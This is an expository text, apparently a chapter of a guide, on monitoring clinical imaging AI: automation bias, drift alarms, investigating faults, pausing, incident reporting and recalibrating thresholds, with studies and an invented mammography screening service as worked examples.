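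Clinicians don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a radiologist gave the second opinion on each case after either an AI or another radiologist gave the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%), because at the chosen threshold it raised more false alarms than the human first readers did, and the second readers didn't correct enough of them.

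### Too many alerts, and fading skills

Frequent false alerts teach clinicians to dismiss them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. If an upgrade triples the flags from one of the invented service's machines, the share of flagged women who have cancer falls from 6% to 2%. Radiologists who adapt by paying less attention to flags might then dismiss a correct one. They also stop complaining about the flags, which hides the fault.

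An independent test of Epic's sepsis model found that it had low sensitivity and could create a heavy burden of alerts (cited in El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, 2026). Many hospitals were already using the model, so widespread use does not prove that clinicians have found a model's faults.

Long-term reliance on AI could also weaken the skills that clinicians need to check it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, counts this among the central risks, especially for trainees. A radiologist who has read few mammograms without AI would be less able to catch its errors, and would struggle if the hospital had to turn it off. Regular sessions without the AI would help preserve these skills and supply the blinded readings that an audit needs.

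### How radiologists monitor AI in practice

For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten of them were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. The most common method was to compare past AI results with radiologists' reports by hand, and only one radiologist described using software to read the reports.

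The main obstacle was time. One radiologist had done the work without pay or recognition of the hours. Another said the supplier had offered no advice on monitoring and no way to send feedback. Staff also had no agreed definition of an AI "adverse event", so they didn't know what to report or to whom.

The researchers invited 36 radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, and more than half declined or didn't reply. Ordinary departments in 2024 were probably doing even less. More hospitals now use AI routinely, but when El Arab and colleagues examined 25 reviews published up to February 2026, they still found little evidence from monitoring in everyday care.

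### Reading the images before seeing the AI's result

Having radiologists decide before they see the AI's suggestion might reduce automation bias. *AI can mislead radiologists* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2026) describes a test of this by Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography exams. In 60 of them, the researchers secretly shifted the AI's suggested category by one step, making it wrong but plausible.

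| | Followed the wrong suggestion | With a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI result shown first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| AI result shown after the radiologist's own reading | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Reading the exam first made little difference, because radiologists often abandoned a correct opinion when the AI contradicted it. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, roughly halved both figures. But radiologists did the heatmap readings last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Half of the exams showed cancer and the AI was wrong unusually often, so these percentages can't predict how often radiologists follow wrong advice in a real screening service.

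Clinicians who classify a finding correctly may still change a patient's management because of a wrong AI estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), when trainee radiologists saw a wrong estimate of a patient's cancer risk, they changed the patient's management to fit it in 19.4% of the cases they had put in the correct BI-RADS category.

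Reading first is still useful for audits, provided that the software saves the radiologist's original opinion before showing the AI's result.

### Error reports that reach a named person

Some AI products have a button for radiologists to agree or disagree with each result. Several of the radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed doubted its value. Busy people don't click, and people who do click tend to do so when the AI is wrong and not when it is right. One radiologist called this "alert reporting" rather than monitoring. The number of clicks therefore doesn't measure how often the AI is wrong, and it may fall simply because people have grown tired of the button.

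A better arrangement described in the same interviews used QR codes. A radiologist who saw an error scanned the code and filled in a short form, which went to the department's AI leads. The leads had paid time to review every form, explain the errors to their colleagues and inform the supplier. Another radiologist had learned that people report more errors when they hear what happened to their last report, and otherwise go back to their old routine. Finlayson and colleagues also want hospitals to acknowledge each concern and tell the clinician about any action taken.

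In the invented service, one click could send the images, the score and both software versions to the person responsible for the AI. The radiologist would only have to choose "false flag", "missed finding" or "something else". AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026), a report from the European Congress of Radiology, raises the question of how much follow-up each rejected result deserves. Fully investigating every one would be impractical, but somebody should read every radiologist's report, because three about the same machine in a week are a good reason to look at its chart.

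### Notices and training

After an upgrade, the hospital can put a notice beside the AI's result, but the evidence for general warnings is discouraging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

A notice is more likely to help if it is specific. It could include the machine, the date, whether to expect too many flags or too few, and where readers should report problems. Staff should remove it once they have tested the new software, or people will stop noticing it. If there is a definite reason to think the AI is missing cancers, hiding its results for that machine is safer than relying on a warning.

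Training can give clinicians direct experience of a failing AI. Without putting patients at risk, a hospital could ask its radiologists to read a set of past screens that includes some deliberately wrong AI results, then show each of them which errors they followed. The set should include many cancers the AI failed to flag, because readers in Taib and colleagues' study had the most difficulty with these.

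Pesapane's team recommends training on an AI's common failures and teaching from cases where it disagreed with the radiologist. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each result, explaining how the system reaches its answers and making sure that users feel accountable for their decisions. These proposals are sensible, but both teams' experiments only measured the bias and didn't test whether training reduces it.

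### Stanford's ensemble for brain haemorrhage

Another approach is to tell the clinician which individual results deserve more doubt. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built such a system at Stanford University for AI that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. It needs only the AI's final answer, so it works with commercial products whose inner workings are secret. It has four steps:

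1. The team trains five models of different designs to do the same task as the commercial AI, using 18,370 public scans.
2. The commercial AI and the five models each examine a new scan and answer yes or no.
3. The system counts how many of the five agree with the commercial AI.
4. It turns this count into a confidence level for the radiologist.

| Commercial AI's answer | More confidence than usual | About the same | Less confidence |
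|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleeding | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

When confidence is low, the radiologist sets the AI's answer aside and reads the scan in the usual way.

The team tested the system on 2,919 scans from Stanford, of which 45% showed bleeding.

| | Commercial AI correct | Commercial AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 (50.7%) | 138 (4.7%) |
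| At least one disagreed | 848 (29.1%) | 454 (15.6%) |

The models mostly agreed on scans with obvious bleeding or a clearly normal brain. They tended to disagree when the bleeding was slight or when something else, such as calcium or a tumour, looked like blood.

The 138 errors in the top row are the most worrying, because the system would have labeled them as trustworthy for the radiologist. In 117 of these cases, the commercial AI and all five models missed a bleed. All six gave the answer "no bleeding" on 964 scans, so this unanimous answer was wrong 12% of the time. Bleeding is less common in most hospital departments than in these scans. If 15% of patients had a bleed and the models performed as well as they did here, the unanimous answer would be wrong about 3% of the time.

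The team also estimated how much the low-confidence warnings would improve accuracy, and how often they would cast doubt on a correct answer.

| Share of scans with bleeding | "Bleeding" answers: accuracy gain | "Bleeding" answers: false alarms | "No bleeding" answers: accuracy gain | "No bleeding" answers: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
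| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The warnings were clearly worthwhile when the AI reported bleeding. The 38% gain looks large because it is relative to a low starting point. When only 5% of scans show bleeding, about half of the AI's "bleeding" answers are wrong. When the AI reported no bleeding, the team judged the warnings worthwhile only where bleeding was common.

These gains are probably overestimated, because the calculation depends on radiologists always reaching the right answer after a warning. No radiologists used the system in the study, and Taib and colleagues' readers missed many cancers even when they read without AI.

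The system also takes work to set up, because each new task needs its own labelled scans and its own models, of which four or five worked best. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that performance differed by patients' sex, age and race, probably because the training data represented some groups poorly.

The Stanford team suggests that a hospital could also track the level of agreement over time to detect drift, though the team hasn't tested this. The method might work well if a supplier replaced the commercial AI without telling the hospital, because the five other models would stay the same and the level of agreement would probably change. It could be less reliable after a scanner upgrade, because all six models would receive the altered images and would still agree if they all began to miss the same bleeds.

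## Investigating an alarm and deciding whether to pause the AI

An alarm on a chart or a run of error reports about one machine signals a problem but rarely shows the cause. The person responsible for the AI has to look for the cause and decide, often before finding it, whether clinicians should keep using the AI.

### The order of the investigation

Suppose the weekly chart for one machine in the invented screening service raises an alarm because the AI flagged 6 of 200 screens (3%) instead of the usual 22. The service could investigate in this order:

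1. **Confirm that the signal is real.** Someone recounts the flags from the AI's own records, in case a dashboard fault or a batch of test images distorted the rate. The next two days bring about 80 more screens, which would normally include nine flags. Chance alone would produce two or fewer less than 1% of the time.
2. **Find when it began, and on which machines.** The change usually starts some days before the alarm. With only 40 screens a day, the median score on each machine gives a clearer date than the number of flags. On a CUSUM chart, the last day on which the running total stood at zero is a good estimate.
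3. **Compare that date with the change log.** A match is only a clue. If the log has two entries a month for a machine, one of them will fall in the three days before a randomly chosen date nearly one time in five. A second machine that changed after the same upgrade, as in Aberdeen, is much stronger evidence.
4. **Rerun the reference set.** A locked model should give stored images the same scores as before. If the scores differ, the AI supplier has some explaining to do. If they match, the fault probably lies in the new images or in how they reach the AI.
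5. **Check the inputs and the data transfer.** Staff look for missing views, altered compression or a different brightness scale. They can also send one exam to the AI twice, once directly and once by the normal route. If the two scores differ, the route is at fault.
6. **Compare the clinicians' own rates over the same period.** If radiologists also recalled fewer women from that machine, the women themselves may have been at lower risk. This check is weaker where radiologists see the AI's results, because they may recall fewer women precisely because the AI flags fewer.

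Rotalinti and colleagues suggest a different order. They would first check whether performance has deteriorated, then look for changes in patients or measurements, and finally review how staff label the cases. This order suits a manufacturer with plenty of confirmed diagnoses. A single hospital could wait months to answer the first question, so it is better off starting with checks that take minutes. It also has little reason to suspect the model first, because a locked model doesn't change by itself and its surroundings change constantly.

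| Likely cause | Pattern it leaves | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or a counting error | One odd point, then normal results | Recount, and look at the next few days |
| Scanner or image-processing upgrade | A sudden shift on one machine, or on every machine with the new version, while radiologists' rates stay steady | Compare machines with and without the new version |
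| Broken data transfer | Missing cases, rejections or repeated default values | Send one exam directly and by the normal route |
| New AI version or altered threshold | A shift on every machine on the same day | Rerun the reference set |
| Different patients | The AI's rate and the radiologists' rate move together | Compare patients of the same age before and after |
| New definition of the disease | Measured accuracy falls while scores and flags stay steady | Apply the new definition to old cases |
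| Different use by staff | Clicks or acceptances change while scores stay steady | Break the figures down by user |

Two causes can overlap, as when a mobile unit gets new software in the same week that it moves to a town with older women. Rotalinti and colleagues say that working out how much each cause contributes to a decline is an open problem. The hospital can still compare women of the same age on that machine before and after the upgrade. If their scores differ too, the move isn't the whole explanation.

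### Three investigations at Mayo Clinic

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of the AI* how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms it developed. Weekly runs dropped to zero for two of the algorithms, and each time the team first checked whether scans were still reaching the algorithm.

One of the two algorithms maps nerve pathways in the brain. The MRI technologists confirmed that the description attached to the scans had changed, so the routing software no longer recognised them. Support staff ran the algorithm on request until the team had rewritten the routing rules. The other algorithm outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning. Its scans still had the right description, but a change in the hospital's technical systems had stopped them from reaching it. Another model was already available, so the team retired this one instead of repairing it.

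The third signal was a jump in the number of times radiologists opened and responded to results from a body composition algorithm. All the extra responses came from one new user, who wanted the results of a different algorithm but was clicking on the wrong entry. The team explained the mistake and improved its training material.

None of the three faults was in a model. They were also fairly easy cases, since a count of zero is hard to misread, and none involved an AI that kept running but gave worse answers.

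### The scanner alarm in RadioGraphics

In RadioGraphics, Venugopal and colleagues give an example closer to the Aberdeen problem. Using studies from one scanner, their graph tracks a triage AI, which helps decide which scans radiologists read first. It plots the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the AI's predictions and a baseline from when the hospital began using the AI.

- In week 6, the scanner gets a software update.
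- In week 7, the divergence crosses its alarm limit.
- In week 8, the team investigates, pauses the AI and carries out a "scoped" rollback, meaning one of limited extent.
- In week 10, with the AI retested and back in use, the divergence is normal again.

The errors were in preprocessing, the steps that prepare an image for the model, such as resizing it or rescaling its brightness. Retraining the model would not have fixed them. Yousef and colleagues likewise regard retraining in pathology as an option after the investigation, not an automatic response to every shift.

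The graph's caption doesn't give a hospital, product name or number of scans, so it is safest to treat the example as a teaching illustration, not a documented incident. Venugopal, Gupta and two colleagues, all then at the company CARPL.ai, had already proposed the measure in *New Epochs in AI Supervision* (2023) as an early warning of changes in an AI's performance.

In this illustrative timetable, the scores are calculated over a rolling window, so scans from before the update probably diluted the scores for the first weeks after it, which would delay the alarm. If the invented service took the same two weeks from upgrade to pause, about 400 women screened on that machine would already have had an affected result. A nightly check of the scanner's software version would have started the investigation in week 6.

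### Identifying the type of shift automatically

Software can help identify the cause of an alarm. A program that Roschewitz and colleagues presented at the MICCAI conference in 2025 is designed to distinguish whether a disease has become more or less common, the images have changed, or both. It doesn't need confirmed diagnoses.

When its tests detect a shift, the program adjusts the baseline to match the estimated new frequency of disease, then compares the image features and the AI's outputs again. For example, if 10% of 1,000 baseline X-rays show pneumonia and an estimated 20% of the new ones do, the program would resample the baseline so that 200 of its 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia.

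| Image features after the adjustment | AI outputs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Match the baseline | Not needed | Only the frequency of disease has changed |
| Still differ | Differed before, match now | Both have changed |
| Still differ | Any other pattern | Only the images have changed |

The team tested this on public collections of chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They created each shift by changing which images went into the test group, and repeated each test 200 times.

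| What changed | Images in the test group | Correct identification |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of disease | 500 | 85% on average |
| Frequency of disease | 1,000 | 95% on average |
| Share of women among chest X-ray patients | 500 | Over 90%, except at one level of change |
| Images and frequency of disease together | 1,000 | 85% on average |

The figure for the share of women means that the program correctly reported a change in the images, but it also reports a change when a hospital replaces a scanner. The team suggests adding recorded details such as age and sex to distinguish a change in patients from a change in equipment.

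The program might also misclassify an upgrade that raises everyone's scores as an increase in disease. It might then adjust for that increase, find that the outputs now match, and report both a technical change and a change in disease. The mammography tests would rarely have exposed this error, because new scanners seldom altered the breast-density AI's outputs. Telling the two changes apart would also be harder in cancer screening, where 250 screens contain about two cancers. The radiologists' own cancer detection rate is a useful check, though it takes longer.

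The right correction depends on whether disease frequency or the images changed. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a correction meant for a change in disease frequency can badly distort an AI's probabilities if the images changed instead.

### Speed, size, cause and impact

While the investigation continues, someone has to decide how urgent the problem is. Rotalinti and colleagues propose judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. Speed ranges from abrupt (days or weeks) to gradual (perhaps 5 to 10 years), and includes the direction of the change. Size can be measured by the fall in AUC, the error in predicted risk, or the number of patients whose care would differ. The cause may be a change in patients, clinical practice, measurements or labels. Impact includes clinical harm, legal duties, data protection, workload, and whether one group suffers more than others, as rural women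 would if the faulty machine were the mobile unit that serves them.

Here is how two opposite failures on one of the invented service's machines would compare.

| | Flags rise from 88 to 264 a month | Flags fall from 88 to 24 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Overnight | Overnight |
| Size | 176 extra flags | 64 missing flags, two or three of them for women with cancer |
| Cause | Image-processing upgrade | Image-processing upgrade |
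| Impact | Extra reading and some needless recalls | Cancers that radiologists may also miss |
| Reasonable first response | Continue for a few days with a specific warning | Hide the AI's results for that machine at once |

Rotalinti and colleagues would consider temporary suspension, an urgent investigation and a report to the authorities for a sudden, large change in a diagnostic or triage system. They would accept closer monitoring and a planned correction for a slow, small change in a screening system. They also want warning and action limits set beforehand.

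The framework contains no numerical limits. Its examples could also mislead a screening service because they pair screening with gradual drift and tolerance of false positives, but a sudden loss of flags can leave a cancer undiscovered for years. The case in the right-hand column above deserves the faster response even though the number of flags changes less.

### Continue, restrict or pause

The Royal College of Radiologists lists closer monitoring, extra sampling and temporary suspension as possible responses when disagreement rises or sensitivity falls. A useful option between a warning and a full suspension is to restrict the AI to machines that still work normally. In the invented service, this would keep it running for 3,200 of the 4,000 monthly screens. Restriction makes sense only if the investigators have checked those machines and know that they aren't about to get the same upgrade.

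A rough calculation supports hiding the AI's results from readers after a downward shift. The affected machine screens about 6.4 women with cancer a month. The AI normally flags 5.6 of them, but after the shift it flags 3.2 and leaves 3.2 unflagged. In Taib and colleagues' pilot study, readers found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they read without its results, and 39% when they could see them. At those rates, hiding the results would help readers find about one more cancer a month among the unflagged ones (3.2 × (0.71 − 0.39)).

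Hiding the AI's results would also remove its help with the 3.2 cancers that it still flags. Leaving false alarms aside, hiding the results is therefore better unless that help raises radiologists' detection of flagged cancers by more than 32 percentage points. Before the shift, this threshold was less than 5 points. The study was small and its cases were unusual, so these numbers are uncertain, but the gap between them is wide.

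### When nobody can do the work without it

Switching off an AI can also cause delays. At Mayo Clinic, an algorithm outlines arteries in the head and neck, and specialists correct the outlines before making three-dimensional images. Cook and colleagues report a median turnaround of 19 minutes when the algorithm produced an outline and 44 minutes when it failed. The algorithm runs about 159 times a week. If staff used the outline from every run, losing it would add as much as 66 hours of turnaround time a week.

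The problem is harder where the AI has replaced a human reader. Suppose the invented service let the AI clear every screen that scored below 20, which is 40% of screens, or 1,600 a month. At a minute per screen, pausing the AI completely would require 27 more hours of radiologists' time each month. Pausing it for only one machine would require a little over five. Many services could find five hours, perhaps by borrowing a reader from another hospital, and move some appointments to the unaffected machines.

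If no reader is available, whether to pause the AI depends on how much a delay would harm patients. In screening, letting unread screens wait a few weeks is usually better than sending women an all-clear that may be wrong, because their next appointment could be years away. In an emergency department, a delay of hours can be fatal, so a flawed triage AI may be worth keeping for a short time, provided staff also have another way to identify urgent cases.

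*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that reports of device incidents are too rare to replace the audits a hospital loses when no radiologist reads the images. A shift in the AI's scores may then be the only warning of a problem. A service without radiologist readings should therefore pause the AI on weaker evidence than one where radiologists read everything, even though pausing is harder for it. Before letting an AI work alone, a hospital should be able to name the people who would take over the reading.

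### Who may stop it, and what takes over

Pausing the AI should be easier than restarting it. Any radiologist can disregard the AI's result for one patient. In the invented service, the senior radiographer on duty could hide the results from one machine, and the person responsible for the AI, or a deputy at weekends, could pause it everywhere. Neither should need approval from a committee or the supplier. In 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital had a committee that could switch off its sepsis model, but a problem caused by an overnight upgrade may need action before a committee can meet.

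Yousef and colleagues want the hospital to assess what changed, and revalidate the AI where warranted, before restarting it. They also expect a named clinical owner and a named technical owner to approve the original launch. The same two people could approve the restart.

A pause should normally hide the AI's results from clinicians but leave the AI running in the background, so investigators keep receiving scores and can see whether a repair works. The display should state that the AI is off for that machine, because a blank space looks just like a normal result.

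People also rely on an AI in ways that managers may not expect. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College, a hospital uses an AI to move urgent head CT scans up the reading list, but the AI is not approved for children. A radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's scan and doesn't mention it, assuming that the AI will prioritise the case. The report on the child's brain haemorrhage comes several hours late. The hospital keeps the AI for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the list. This is a good fallback because it protects children without relying on anyone to remember the AI's limits. When a hospital pauses an AI, managers need to tell everyone who might assume it is still prioritising scans, including staff who never open its results.

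### Patients who already had a wrong result

Pausing protects only future patients. The hospital must also review the period between the start of the fault and the pause. If the start date is uncertain, the review should begin at the last date the AI was known to be working correctly.

Suppose the fault affected one machine for ten working days, during which 400 women were screened, about three of them with cancer, and the AI flagged 12 screens instead of the expected 44. If the upgrade lowered all the scores but kept their order, the AI should also have flagged the 32 highest-scoring screens below the threshold. A radiologist could reread these in about half an hour. On average, they would include one cancer, which the first radiologist may already have found.

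If the order may have changed, this shortcut isn't safe, and somebody should re-read all 388 unflagged screens, which would take about six and a half hours at a minute each. In either case, the second reading should be blinded. The service should quickly contact women who need further tests and explain why it looked at their images again.

After an upward shift, the review covers women the service recalled because of a false flag. A radiologist can check those still waiting for tests and cancel appointments that are no longer justified. For a triage AI, reviewers should look for urgent cases that waited too long, since a radiologist eventually reads every scan.

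### Reporting the incident

The hospital should save the affected images, scores, software versions and logs before anyone repairs the fault, because a repair can overwrite the evidence. It should report the problem to the AI's supplier straight away, even if the cause is still uncertain, because other hospitals may be about to install the same upgrade.

In the United Kingdom, the Royal College tells departments to use their own incident system and the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which accepts reports about medical devices as well as medicines. The College also recommends discussing AI errors at the regular meetings where radiologists learn from mistakes. In the United States, a hospital can voluntarily report a problem to the FDA when nobody has suffered serious harm.

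A useful report includes the dates, the number of patients, the change in the flag rate and a few examples. It should identify both the AI and the scanner, with the serial number and software version of each. If it names only the AI, the scanner's manufacturer may never learn that its upgrade caused the problem.

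## Restoring performance with new thresholds, rollback or retraining

Once the investigation has found a likely cause, the hospital and its suppliers can choose among six remedies. The times in this table are rough estimates and exclude testing.

| Remedy | Speed | Data needed | Main risk | Who can authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Hours to days | A reference set | Old faults return | The hospital, with the supplier of the software |
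| Repairing the input | Hours to weeks | A few cases sent by the old and new routes | The repair misses another altered input | The hospital, with the AI supplier's agreement |
| New threshold | Days if based on the flag rate, months if based on confirmed cancers | Several hundred screens, or about 100 cancers | More missed cancers or more false flags | The AI's manufacturer, or the hospital within limits the manufacturer sets |
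| Automatic recalibration | One to three weeks | 250 to 500 unlabelled cases from each machine | It hides a real change in the patients | The manufacturer, on terms its regulator has accepted |
| Retraining | Months | Often thousands of labelled cases | The AI gets worse on older machines | The manufacturer, often with a regulator's permission |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | None | More work for staff, and no help from the AI | The hospital |

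The best first remedy is usually the one that changes the AI least. Repairing a data feed keeps the tested model unchanged, whereas retraining produces a new, untested one.

### Rollback

Rollback is the quickest fix when the AI itself has changed and the hospital has kept the old version. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a guide to managing such products, recommends deciding before the full release what will trigger a rollback. In the invented screening service, the trigger could be fewer than 12 flags in the first 200 screens from any machine. The AI normally flags 22 in 200, and a count below 12 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

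A hospital can't do this alone if the supplier hosts the model. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (2026) points out that hospitals can't access the weights of such models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also recommends that a failed test lead to a rollback and a report to the hospital's AI safety committee.

Rolling back a scanner upgrade is harder. The scanner's manufacturer has to agree, and may refuse if the new version fixes a security fault. Radiologists may also prefer the new images. In Aberdeen their accuracy rose slightly after the upgrade, so a rollback would have helped the AI but might have made the radiologists less accurate. If the scanner allows it, it is better to give radiologists the new images and send the AI a copy processed in the old way.

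### Repairing the input

If the fault lies in how data reach the AI, the hospital can correct the data without changing the model, as Mayo Clinic did when it linked a new laboratory code to its model's troponin input. After a laboratory switches its units for creatinine, software can divide each new result by 88.4 to convert it to the old units before the model receives it. The software must not convert results from before the switch, or a normal value of 1.0 will become 0.01.

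Image exports can need a similar repair. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, exported the same eye scan in three file formats. The pixels differed only subtly, but a model that outlines the layers of the eye was accurate on just one of the three. On another it drew the retina with gaps, and on the third it failed to outline a membrane in front of the retina. A clinic with this problem could return to the export format the model was trained on.

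A model should be retested after even a small repair. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends reassessing a model's claimed performance after any change to how its inputs are matched, just as after retraining or a threshold change.

### A separate threshold for each machine

When the AI still ranks cases well but its scores have shifted, a new threshold may be enough. In Aberdeen, Kheiron had to calculate one for each version of the machines' software. In Switzerland, Blum and colleagues studied the effect of separate thresholds for different makes of machine, using iCAD's ProFound AI version 3.1. Their data included 130 known cancers, 15 of which were interval cancers diagnosed within a year of screening.

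| | Siemens | Philips | GE | All machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 | 22,673 |
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 | 130 |
| **One threshold** | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Screens flagged | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% | 83.8% |
| **Separate thresholds** | 37 | 16 | 30 | – |
| Screens flagged | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% | 85.4% |

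With separate thresholds, the AI flagged about 1,300 fewer screens and found two more cancers overall. On the Philips machines, it flagged about 200 more screens and found four more cancers. On the Siemens machines, it flagged about 1,250 fewer screens and missed two more cancers. The AI would still have flagged twice as many screens as the 6.3% that radiologists had referred to a joint discussion.

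These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds and measured their effect on the same screens. A threshold chosen this way partly fits chance features of the sample, but they had too few cancers to set some aside for a separate test. With only 35 cancers on the Philips machines, a single one changes sensitivity by almost 3 percentage points, and the margin of error runs from 60% to 90%.

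The thresholds also depend on a value judgement. The researchers maximised Youden's index, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. In the invented service, where 1,000 screens include 8 cancers and 992 healthy women, equal weighting treats one missed cancer as being as bad as 124 false flags (992 / 8). A service that considers a missed cancer worse than 124 false flags should choose a lower threshold.

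Separate thresholds also make scores harder for radiologists to interpret. A score of 20 would be above the threshold on a Philips machine but far below it on a Siemens one, and the same radiologist may read images from both within a minute. Displaying "flagged" or "not flagged" beside the score would reduce confusion.

### Which cases to use for setting a threshold

An AI threshold set on one manufacturer's mammography images can perform poorly on another's. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish screening mammograms, setting each threshold so that the AI would find as many cancers as two radiologists reading together. With thresholds set on Philips images, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers on GE images than with thresholds set on GE images. When GE thresholds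 were used on Philips images, the systems found 11% to 33% more cancers, but false positives rose by 63% to 442%.

All three systems were better at ranking Philips images than GE images, while the Swiss product was better at ranking GE images. A hospital therefore can't assume that a make of machine is good or bad for AI in general.

The sample used to set the thresholds should also match the service's usual mix of ages and breast densities. When Schurz and colleagues set the thresholds using only women in their forties, false positives in the whole screening population rose by 130% to 232%. Leaving out women with the densest breasts raised false positives by 27% to 35%, even though the AUC hardly changed.

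The sample doesn't have to be very large. Schurz and colleagues compared a full year of about 41,000 screens with a sample of 5,201, which contained all 867 cancers and five healthy screens for each. After they weighted the healthy screens to restore their true proportion, the two sets gave statistically similar results. A hospital can use this method to save computing time, but it still has to identify the cancer cases to include.

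### Changing a threshold in live use

A service that can't wait for cancers to be confirmed can set a temporary threshold from the flag rate. Suppose new image processing has raised the scores from one of the invented service's machines. The service could rank that machine's latest 400 screens by score and put the threshold just below the 44th highest, which restores a flag rate of 11%. Because 400 is a small sample, the true rate would probably be between 8% and 14%.

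*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, describes a trial installation that needed a similar adjustment. The researchers, many of them at Google, ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 women's screens at two London services in the winter of 2023–24. Their threshold, set on 2016 data, produced far too many flags, so they changed it after about two weeks.

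| | First service | Second service |
|---|---|---|
| AI flag rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader's recall rate, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI flag rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader's recall rate, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The first service just met the target of at most 2 percentage points above the first reader, but the second was still more than 5 points above. The researchers also wanted to keep the number of cases needing a further decision below 2.5 times the usual level.

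Weekly variation made it hard to choose a good threshold. The first service contributed only 300 to 400 screens a week, so chance alone could move a flag rate of 11% by more than 3 points in either direction. The mix of women also changed from week to week. Women attending for the first time have no earlier images for comparison, and in the researchers' older data the first reader recalled 11.8% of them, against 5.5% of all women. A week with many first-time attenders would raise the human recall rate that the AI was supposed to match. At the first service, that rate rose by almost a percentage point between the two periods.

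The first service found only 23 cancers during the whole study, or two or three a week, which was too few to tell quickly whether the new threshold had made the AI miss more of them. The AI still ranked screens well, with an AUC of 0.98, which suggests that the threshold was the right thing to change.

The cause was probably a combination of newer machines, radiologists who had become more selective and a different mix of cases, according to Kelly and colleagues. In their older data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of screens from a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those from its predecessor. They expect new thresholds to compensate for moderate changes, but think a large change in the images may require retraining.

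### Automatic recalibration

Recalibration means adjusting the scores or thresholds so that the system performs as intended again, without retraining it. The automatic correction that Roschewitz and colleagues tested on mammograms in 2023 is called Unsupervised Prediction Alignment. "Unsupervised" means that it needs no confirmed diagnoses. Instead of moving the threshold, it changes the scores in three steps:

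1. It collects the AI's scores from a reference set and from recent images taken on the changed machine. For any score, it can then work out what share of each group scored the same or lower.
2. It matches scores that have the same position in the two groups, and draws straight lines between the matched points.
3. It uses these lines to convert every new score from that machine.

The formula is

s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)),

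where s is the original score and s′ the corrected one. F_new(s) is the share of recent scores at or below s, and F_ref⁻¹ finds the reference score with the same share at or below it.

Suppose that each group has only five women. They don't have to be the same women.

| Position in the group | Reference score | Score after the upgrade | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 22 | 10 |
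| Second | 20 | 34 | 20 |
| Third | 30 | 46 | 30 |
| Fourth | 50 | 62 | 50 |
| Highest | 80 | 90 | 80 |

With a threshold of 60, the AI flags one woman in the reference group but two after the upgrade. The woman who scored 62 ranks fourth of five, so her score becomes 50 and the AI no longer flags her. If the next woman scores 76, halfway between 62 and 90, her corrected score is 65, halfway between 50 and 80, so the AI flags her.

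The team tested the method on mammograms and on tissue slides from two hospitals that stained them differently from the hospitals in the training data.

| Images | Youden's index before | Youden's index after |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto mammograms | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens mammograms | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE mammograms | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Tissue slides, first hospital | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Tissue slides, second hospital | 0.859 | 0.863 |

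Even where Youden's index barely moved, the method largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. Unlike separate thresholds, it also keeps the meaning of a given score roughly the same on every machine. The team measured this with the expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of cancer and how often cancer was present. The error was 0.13 on the reference images, and on a new machine it was 0.29 before the correction and 0.14 after.

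About 250 recent cases were enough to correct the mammography scores, and 500 gave stable, nearly optimal results. One machine in the invented service would produce 250 cases in just over six working days. Each machine needs its own correction, so that an upgrade to one doesn't affect the others.

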